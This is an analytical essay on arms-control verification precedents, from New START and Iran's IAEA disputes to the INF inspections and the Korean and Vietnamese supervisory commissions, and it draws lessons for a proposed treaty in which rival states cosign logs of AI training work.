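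In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for another year. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) describes an offer to keep the numerical ceilings, with no mention of restoring inspections or data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a US response (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*), and President Trump called for a better one. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States was still refusing to discuss the limits. In October the Kremlin again urged talks, and Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and China's President Xi, according to the Vietnamese news report *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm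 trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026).

Russia refused to provide the data for almost three years, until it was no longer obliged to. The United States did not accept Putin's conditions for providing it.

### Iran's camera recordings, 2021–2022

Iran's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. In a 2015 deal with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran's parliament responded with a law that ended the extra monitoring on 23 February 2021.

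Two days before that deadline, Iran's atomic energy organisation and the IAEA announced a compromise. Iran would continue to honour its safeguards agreement in full, and a temporary understanding would cover some of the other monitoring. The details were confidential, but the Arms Control Association, a US research group, reported Iran's description of them. Iran would keep recording for three months without showing the agency the results, then hand over the recordings if it got sanctions relief or erase them if it didn't. The head of the Iranian organisation, Ali-Akbar Salehi, said in IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021) that in that case Iran would also take down the cameras.

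Iran's case is the closest here to textbook coercion, because Iran stated what it was withholding, what it wanted, the deadline, and what it would destroy if the deadline passed. Iran could argue that it had no obligation to hand over the recordings, since it had agreed to the extra monitoring voluntarily and the United States had abandoned the deal first.

Iran did not hold to the deadline. The Iran Primer reports that the arrangement expired on 22 May 2021 and that the speaker of parliament declared the next day that the agency would definitely not get the footage. A day later, Iran and the agency extended the arrangement by a month. Iran had reason to hesitate, because carrying out its threat to erase the recordings would have left it with nothing to trade.

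Sanctions remained in place. In June 2022, after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised Iran over unexplained traces of uranium, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. There is no public sign that it ever handed over the recordings from the previous 15 months.

The host of a cosigned log would have much the same power, because the entries stay on its own machines and the witnesses receive only hashes. If Iran had sent the agency a hash of each day's footage, inspectors could have checked whether any footage they later received had been edited. They still could not have watched the footage without Iran's consent or stopped Iran from deleting it. A treaty would therefore also need to require the host to open log entries on request. It could also require the host to deposit encrypted copies with one neutral state and the key with another. The host could no longer threaten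 to destroy the only copy, but it would have to trust the two neutral states not to combine the copies and the key to read its records.

### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) called the suspension of its inspections after the attacks "inevitable". On 9 September the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran warned that the deal would be void if UN sanctions returned. They did, and on 20 October Ali Larijani, a senior Iranian security official, announced that Iran had cancelled the agreement. JNS, a news agency, quotes Larijani as saying that the IAEA could submit any request to Iran's Supreme National Security Council for review. The council could then grant or refuse access that Iran owed under its safeguards agreement.

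Newsday reported in February 2026 that Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once since the attacks, except for a power plant under construction. But in a letter that month, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression. A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February. According to Arab News' account of the IAEA's November report, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities.

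The agency has no data of its own to withhold in return, so its members have applied political pressure. The agency's board passed resolutions in November 2025 and June 2026, and in September 2026 it referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

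Iran's demands have since grown. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026), an Arabic news report of 18 November, Grossi says that the Cairo agreement dealt with Iran's practical concerns about the bombed sites, such as safety and contamination, but that Iran now wants a wider political agreement before inspectors return. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. Iran's terms for ending the war include lifting sanctions and releasing frozen assets.

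On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on inspections (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remained (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections*, 2026). Iran, China and Russia instead call for an end to the attacks and credible guarantees against new ones before inspections fully resume, according to *Iran, China, Russia Set Conditions for Resuming IAEA Inspections* in Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah.

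After about a year and a half, the International Atomic Energy Agency still does not know where Iran's enriched uranium is. The missing material includes roughly 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb.

Iran's refusal is partly a bargaining position and partly a response to a plausible fear. Gharibabadi claimed that the agency probably wanted to see the damaged sites to judge how well American weapons had worked. Whether or not he was right, any state under attack has reason to hide the damage.

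The host of an AI log could face the same problem. If someone bombed or hacked one of its data centres, the next checkpoints might show how much of the work had stopped. Padding would hide this only if the logging machines survived. A treaty could let a host under attack send a neutral state a hash of each checkpoint combined with a random value, and disclose the checkpoint months later. That would commit the host to its record at the time without helping the attacker, although the parties would need to agree on what counts as an attack.

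### The silent stations of August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and released radioactive material. Outside experts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia hosts several stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and send the results to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reports that the two stations nearest the accident, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting two days after the explosion. Meduza (2019) reported that two stations in Siberia also went silent after 13 August.

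Russia blamed network problems and made no demand. It also said that sending the data was voluntary, in a statement included in the University of Vienna's (2019) timeline of the events. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, which made it harder to call Russia's failure to send the data a breach.

The timing made the technical explanation look doubtful. The University of Vienna's timeline cites a simulation in which the radioactive plume reached Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August. Arms Control Wonk's *Guest Post* (2019) considers the odds that several detectors would fail independently at once. If, for illustration, each of the seven stations that Meduza counted in Russia were independently offline 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least four being offline at once would be about one in 5,000. But Russia's Defence Ministry ran the stations, so a fault in a shared network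 could have taken several offline together. That would explain the number of failures, but not why the first two came just as the plume was due.

The ministry that controlled the sensors had also carried out the missile test, so it had the most to hide. Officials had already admitted to the accident, but particles in the air filters could still have revealed what kind of device had exploded.

The CTBTO contacted the stations at once and published the simulation, but it could not impose a penalty. By 20 August its head, Lassina Zerbo, had announced that the stations at Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and sending their backlog of data. The organisation did not then comment on two other stations that had stopped sending data.

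The gap in the data could not have hidden the explosion. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that four international stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion. In Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis argues that the network is too dense for one country to conceal an event by withholding data.

### Did withholding work?

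| Case | Who refused | Did others call it a breach? | Did retaliation in kind help? | Did the data arrive later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2023–2026 | Russia, as the inspected party | Yes, but Russia disputed it | No | No |
| Iran's recordings, 2021–2022 | Iran, as the inspected party | Disputed, because Iran considered the monitoring voluntary | The agency had nothing to withhold | Apparently not |
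| Iran's bombed sites, since June 2025 | Iran, as the inspected party | Yes, but Iran disputed it | The agency had nothing to withhold | Not by November 2026 |
| Russian stations, August 2019 | Russia, as the stations' host, if the silence was deliberate | The organisation imposed no penalty | Nobody tried it | At least in part |

States use verification data as leverage. Russia and Iran both set political conditions for providing it, most of which better monitoring arrangements would not have met. Neither state's conditions had been met by November 2026, but the other side had not received the data either. A rival witness might therefore keep withholding its signature long after it is clear that the host will not give in.

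Reciprocity has had only one real test, when the United States took countermeasures against Russia for not honouring a treaty. It failed, because the countermeasures denied Russia the treaty's benefits but evidently did not hurt it enough to change its mind. In the stand-off model, a threat is credible when the state that makes it loses less per day than its target. Russia may have thought it would lose less than the United States, since the United States publishes a good deal about its own forces.

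Withholding data achieved least in the case with the shortest interruption, because other countries' sensors had already recorded the explosion. No outsider could have supplied Russia's warhead declarations or Iran's camera footage. The interruption after the explosion is weak evidence, since it is a single episode and may have been a technical fault, but it fits the argument for having enough neutral witnesses that no rival's signature is essential.

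Exceptions also tended to expand. Russia applied a clause meant for problems at individual sites to its whole territory, and a pause introduced for the pandemic continued after it ended. An allowance for witness outages should therefore apply to a named machine and end on a fixed date, unless a neutral state confirms that the fault persists.

### Withholding a signature on someone else's record

All of these states withheld information about themselves, whereas a rival witness would withhold its signature from the host's record. Iran can say that inspections expose it to attack, and Russia may have wanted to protect a weapon design. But a witness reveals almost nothing about itself by signing the host's checkpoint, so it would find it harder to justify a refusal on security grounds.

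The damage from missed signatures is also easier to repair than the loss of Iran's recordings, which nobody can recreate if Iran erased them. If B misses a week of checkpoints and then signs the next one, its signature covers all the entries from that week. It can't show that A didn't alter those entries before B signed, but signatures that other witnesses made during the week can.

A witness may lose less by refusing to sign its rival's log than Russia lost when it stopped sending data. Russia gave up the detailed US data that it would have received in return. A witness can refuse to sign and still receive every checkpoint, unless it has a log of its own that needs its rival's signature.

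The closest parallel to a refused cosignature came from the inspecting side. The IAEA says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, and the State Department would not certify that Russia was complying with New START. Both withheld their endorsement because they had not been able to check the country's conduct, much as a witness should refuse to sign when a consistency proof fails. But a cosignature does not endorse the host's conduct, so a witness can sign a checkpoint even if it suspects the host of cheating.

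In their joint statement, Iran, China and Russia complained that the IAEA had issued warnings before each round of strikes and that the attackers had used those warnings to justify the attacks. A host might fear that its rivals would use a missing signature in the same way. The treaty should state that a missing signature is not evidence of forbidden AI work.

### The exchanges that made no news

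These cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often states withhold data. New START worked for most of its life, even though its two parties were adversaries and either could have refused to cooperate. By February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications, or about six a day for 12 years. They had also carried out 328 inspections, at a rate close to the maximum of 36 a year until the pandemic. The exchanges and inspections continued through Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and few of them made the news.

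The record may also understate how well coercion works. A state could privately threaten to stop sending data, get what it wants and keep sending it. This would leave no gap in the data, and neither government would have much reason to disclose it. Failed threats are easier to find because the data stop, so the failures of Russia and Iran don't show that a rival witness's threats would fail too.

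## How joint commissions of rival states have handled votes and accusations

New START required the United States and Russia to both sign a report at the end of each of the 328 inspections they carried out. These reports are the closest precedent for a rival's cosignature. The practice began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. It continued under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which cut their long-range arsenals.

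### Inspection reports with two signatures

After an INF inspection, the two sides had four hours to finish the paperwork at the site. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the leader of the inspection team and one of the host's escorts signed the report, and each country kept a copy. The visitors wrote the record and the host countersigned it, which is the reverse of their roles in a cosigned log. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the same routine in practice. The American and Soviet team chiefs both signed before the inspectors left.

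The two sides had agreed on most of the contents earlier in the day. An inspector and an escort signed each measurement as they took it. Only the host could use the camera, but it had to photograph what the inspectors asked for on their instant film, and each side got a print. The START protocol, also on the Federation of American Scientists site, kept these rules and added a tolerance of 3 per cent, so a missile declared to be 20 metres long could measure between 19.4 and 20.6 metres. A log treaty could set a similar tolerance for the dates on cosignatures, so that nobody could base an accusation on two clocks that differ by a few seconds.

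According to an American analysis of START published by the Federation of American Scientists, inspection reports had to include the facts that lead to a conclusion but not the conclusion itself. This was partly to support the US view that governments, not inspectors in the field, judge compliance. If an escort declared ten missiles and the inspection team counted twelve, both could sign a report giving the two numbers without accusing or excusing anyone. A cosignature on a log checkpoint is limited in much the same way.

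In practice, a signature sometimes also certified good conduct. In a volume from the National Academies Press, an American speaker says that inspectors who watched the Soviet Union destroy missiles signed the report once they were "completely satisfied" with the procedure. When a base closed, they signed to confirm that it could no longer support the banned missiles. A host may want such certificates. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that a cheating state may use a verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". A log treaty should therefore keep inspectors' findings in a separate document, so that a rival could refuse to sign the findings and still cosign the checkpoint.

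The INF, START and New START treaties all let the signatories disagree inside the inspection report. Under the INF protocol, the host could add written comments, and any question that the two sides couldn't resolve went into the report with the host's explanation and the photographs. Under START, an escort who thought the inspectors had broken the rules could have the complaint included in the report with the team leader's reply, and inspectors could complain about escorts in the same way. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA*, a US government commentary on that treaty, inspectors could enter ambiguities or comments and the host could enter clarifications. Either side could therefore object and still sign, and the report would show later that it had objected.

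An hourly checkpoint is a poor place for an exchange like that, because machines sign it. The missile treaties suggest using a monthly report instead. At factories where inspectors were permanently stationed, the team delivered a report within three days of the end of each month, and both sides signed it. Officials from the host and each witness state could sign a similar report on the log, listing the month's missed signatures and failed proofs with each government's explanation.

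### When someone refuses to sign

None of the three treaties' rules on inspection reports provides for a refusal to sign, and no refusal is known. Judging by the rules, a refusal would have done little damage, because the inspectors would still have had the measurements and photographs from earlier in the day, and their government could have reached its own verdict. An outsider would have been worse off, because there would have been no final text that both sides had accepted.

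Signers have more power when something cannot proceed without their signature. The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but a new type of aircraft needed unanimous approval. In September 2018, 22 members spent ten days examining a Russian Tu-214 outside Moscow. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018) quotes the Russian military's newspaper, which reported that the others certified the plane but the head of the American delegation refused to sign and gave no reason. That is one side's account, and the United States did approve the aircraft later that month. Even so, one delegation was able to delay a technical finding without identifying a technical fault. Requiring a signer who refuses to name the failed check would prevent this.

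### The X-ray dispute at Votkinsk

American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk, a Soviet factory that assembled long-range missiles, to make sure no banned SS-20s left it. They planned to X-ray departing railcars with a machine called CargoScan. In late February 1990, according to an account on the Federation of American Scientists site, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, to the joint operating procedures and to the radiation safety rules. The American commander answered point by point, citing the treaty and a memorandum signed two months earlier, but the Soviet officials interpreted those documents differently.

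A missile then left the factory while the two sides were still arguing about whether the machine was ready. Lifflander (2015) calls this a rare low point for the treaty and recalls that the American side declared an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. US Secretary of State James Baker protested in person. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, and took it as a sign of fear that conservative critics would use the episode against new arms agreements. Delegations flew in from Moscow and Washington, and the two sides settled the matter within the month.

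The word "ambiguity" probably helped, because an ambiguity could end with a better procedure, whereas an accusation of a violation would have required the Soviet Union to confess or deny. A log treaty could similarly use a neutral term for a failed proof, such as "unresolved checkpoint", until the host has had time to repair the log.

Disputed questions from Votkinsk went first to the two governments and then to the treaty's Special Verification Commission in Geneva, according to another Federation of American Scientists page on the inspections. The commission had two delegations, whose heads took turns presiding, so a decision needed the agreement of both. Its discussions were confidential, but the documents recording its results were not, unless both sides agreed to keep them secret. In its first 18 months it produced the memorandum that the American commander cited, with six annexes on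 equipment, notifications and other practical matters.

The same commission achieved almost nothing in its last big dispute. In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. VERTIC's *Design Matters* (2018) reports that the commission met in 2016 for the first time in 13 years and again in December 2017. Russia denied the charge at both meetings. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, arguing that US missile-defence launchers in eastern Europe could fire cruise missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

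The commission also needed both sides to agree in 1989, when it worked, so that rule doesn't explain this failure very well. VERTIC blames much of it on the end of INF inspections in 2001. By the time of the dispute, the two delegations had no jointly signed measurements of the missile, and the United States had not fully explained the basis for its claim. But inspections might not have saved the treaty. Some analysts think Russia built the missile partly because China, India and Pakistan were acquiring similar weapons, and a state that no longer wants a treaty has little reason to help clear up a dispute.

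### Raw data that one side can read

Access to data caused disputes even when both powers could receive the same signals. Missiles on test flights send measurements back to the ground by radio, and each power listened to the other's transmissions. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* explains that the SALT II treaty of 1979 let each side encrypt these signals unless doing so impeded verification, but the treaty gave no workable test for when it did. The Soviet Union encrypted more and more of its signals, and in January 1984 President Reagan accused it of breaking the rule. The Soviet Union held that verification should collect only what a treaty required. Both governments had a case, because the signals helped to verify the treaty but also to estimate a missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit.

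New START replaced SALT II's vague standard with a number. Each year the two countries would agree to exchange flight data on an equal number of launches, up to five each, and the launching country would choose which ones. This left less to argue about, but it let the launching country leave out its most interesting tests. A log treaty could fix the number of entries without letting the host choose them. For example, inspectors could open 200 entries a month, picked at random after the host has committed to the checkpoint. A duty to open "sufficient" entries would be too vague, as SALT II's standard was.

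### Commissions with two members from each side

The missile treaties' commissions had no neutral members. In Korea and Vietnam, each warring side nominated supposedly impartial countries to watch the other. Argentina and Brazil later set up an agency with no outsiders on its governing body.

| | Korea, from 1953 | Vietnam, from 1973 | Argentina and Brazil, from 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side's members | Sweden and Switzerland | Canada and Indonesia | Two Argentines |
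| The other side's members | Poland and Czechoslovakia | Poland and Hungary | Two Brazilians |
| Main task | Check that neither side brought in reinforcements or new types of weapon | Supervise the ceasefire | Check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use |
| Can one side outvote the other? | No | No, decisions had to be unanimous | No |

The Korean armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified although both were Soviet allies, and the side that nominated them could expect their sympathy. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was therefore liable to split two against two whenever an inspection might embarrass one side. Because two of the four members might refuse, no safe quorum would have guaranteed a result.

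The commission's ten inspection teams were also stationed at named ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, so they would miss weapons that crossed the border elsewhere unless the commission agreed to send a mobile team. The United Nations Command, which led the forces on the southern side, complained that the North was bringing in aircraft and obstructing inspections. Sweden and Switzerland themselves asked to shrink or dissolve the commission. In 1956 the Command suspended the inspections in the South, and all the teams withdrew to the demilitarised zone. A year later the Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new types of weapon.

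An odd number of members would have broken the ties, and another commission under the same armistice offers a partial test of how much that would have helped. It looked after prisoners who did not want to go home, had the same four members plus India as chairman, and decided by majority vote. It could take decisions, but officials from the prisoners' home countries interviewed only a minority of them before time ran out, partly because many refused to attend. The supervisory commission would have faced a similar limit, because both Korean governments and their allies wanted to rearm. A vote of three to two would not have opened a northern railway yard or changed American plans to modernise the forces in the South.

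The later history of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea shows that nominated members are vulnerable to their host state. After communist rule ended in eastern Europe, North Korea no longer regarded its nominees as friendly. It forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. Swedish and Swiss officers remain on the southern side at Panmunjom but have little left to supervise. A log treaty should not let a host remove a witness whose government has changed its politics.

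The rules of the International Commission of Control and Supervision in Vietnam required unanimity. If the four members could not agree on a report, they could send their differing views to the parties, but these did not count as reports of the commission. Canadian officials complained that the Polish and Hungarian delegates blocked or delayed findings against North Vietnam. Because dissenting views had no official standing, Canada began publishing its own. Canada left at the end of July 1973, after six months, and Iran replaced it. The commission lasted until North Vietnam won the war in 1975.

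The Vietnam commission's provision for dissent was weaker than the one in the missile treaties. An INF inspector and escort could disagree about much of what they had seen and still produce one official document containing both opinions. In Vietnam, a single objection stripped a report of its official status, which rewarded the objector. A log treaty should let the arbiter issue a report with dissents attached, and the report should remain official however many governments object.

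The commission would probably have failed even without the unanimity rule. Neither Vietnamese side stopped fighting, and the commission's observers, about 1,160 in all, had no enforcement power and depended on both armies for safe access. With majority voting, it might have published more findings, but the two sides' nominees would still have been evenly divided and the war would have continued.

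Each side could choose members whom the other did not trust, although being chosen by one side did not make Sweden, Switzerland or Canada worse observers. The INF protocol addressed this problem for individual inspectors. For the teams stationed at factories, each country proposed up to 200 names, and the other had 20 days to reject anyone it found unacceptable. If rivals chose neutral witnesses for a log this way, neither could appoint a friendly state over the other's objection, but they might run out of states acceptable to both.

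### Former rivals who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both had secret uranium enrichment programmes under military rule. Since 1991 they have run the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. Its four-member governing commission could deadlock as easily as the one in Korea, but the agency is still working after 35 years.

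Inspectors from ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear safeguards agency, count and measure nuclear material at the site, so a disagreement between the two countries starts from figures that both have had a chance to check. The IAEA also inspects the sites under a four-way agreement and draws its own conclusions, so two friendly neighbours could not cover up a diversion of material merely by endorsing each other's accounts. Two hosts that witness each other's AI logs would also need an outside witness to guard against such collusion.

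The agency owes at least as much to politics. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries by 1985, and the two presidents visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants before the agency existed. By the time inspections started, neither country had much to gain from a false accusation. Neither is known to have formally accused the other of diverting material since, so the agency's record is weak evidence of how mutual inspection would work in a serious dispute. The record is better evidence that inspection can preserve existing trust than that it can create trust.

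### The Kara Sea event of 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor (about magnitude 3.3) near the Russian archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. American satellites had detected activity at the nuclear test site there at about the same time. Some US officials suspected a nuclear test, which Russia had promised not to conduct, and the United States asked Russia for an explanation. The suspicion reached the press before the end of the month. Russia replied that the tremor was an earthquake.

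Stations in several countries had recorded the tremor, including some in the monitoring network then being built for the test-ban treaty. Independent seismologists could therefore use much of the same data as the government. They placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. Its waves looked more like those of an earthquake than an explosion, and a smaller tremor followed about four hours later in nearly the same place, as often happens after earthquakes.

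In early November the Central Intelligence Agency announced that a panel of outside experts had concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the site. The United States had in effect withdrawn its suspicion after about 11 weeks, without a vote by any joint commission. Public data made the suspicion hard to sustain, but the government also had to be willing to consult outsiders and publish an answer it might have found embarrassing. The data did not show what Russia had been doing at the test site, and the satellite images stayed secret.

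### The accusation against China in 2026

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes and muffled explosions to hide them from seismic stations. China denied it. The CTBTO, the test-ban organisation in Vienna, replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time.

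Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, some 700 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. He argued that the event was an explosion and not an earthquake. The test-ban organisation, whose network includes the station, confirmed that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause from those data alone. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, so a smaller or muffled one might leave no clear trace.

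China and the United States both receive the network's data, and researchers can request access, so neither government could hide the recording or invent one. The recording didn't settle the dispute, because a faint signal from one station can be interpreted in more than one way. By contrast, several stations recorded a larger event in 1997, and its location alone made a test unlikely. The United States may also have unpublished intelligence on the 2020 event, which nobody else can assess. There is no known retraction of the accusation.

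An arbiter using the rules for alleged forks would have to call the American claim unproven. China could not have it declared refuted, because no seismic record can show that a muffled explosion did not happen. The host of a log would likewise be unable to refute a rival's accusation that it had kept a training run out of the log.

The test-ban treaty has a procedure for such cases. A member can request an on-site inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty organisation's executive council vote for it. Neither the accuser nor the accused has a veto, but 22 states can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. Nobody could use the procedure against China in 2026 because the treaty is not in force. It still needs ratification by China and the United States, among others.
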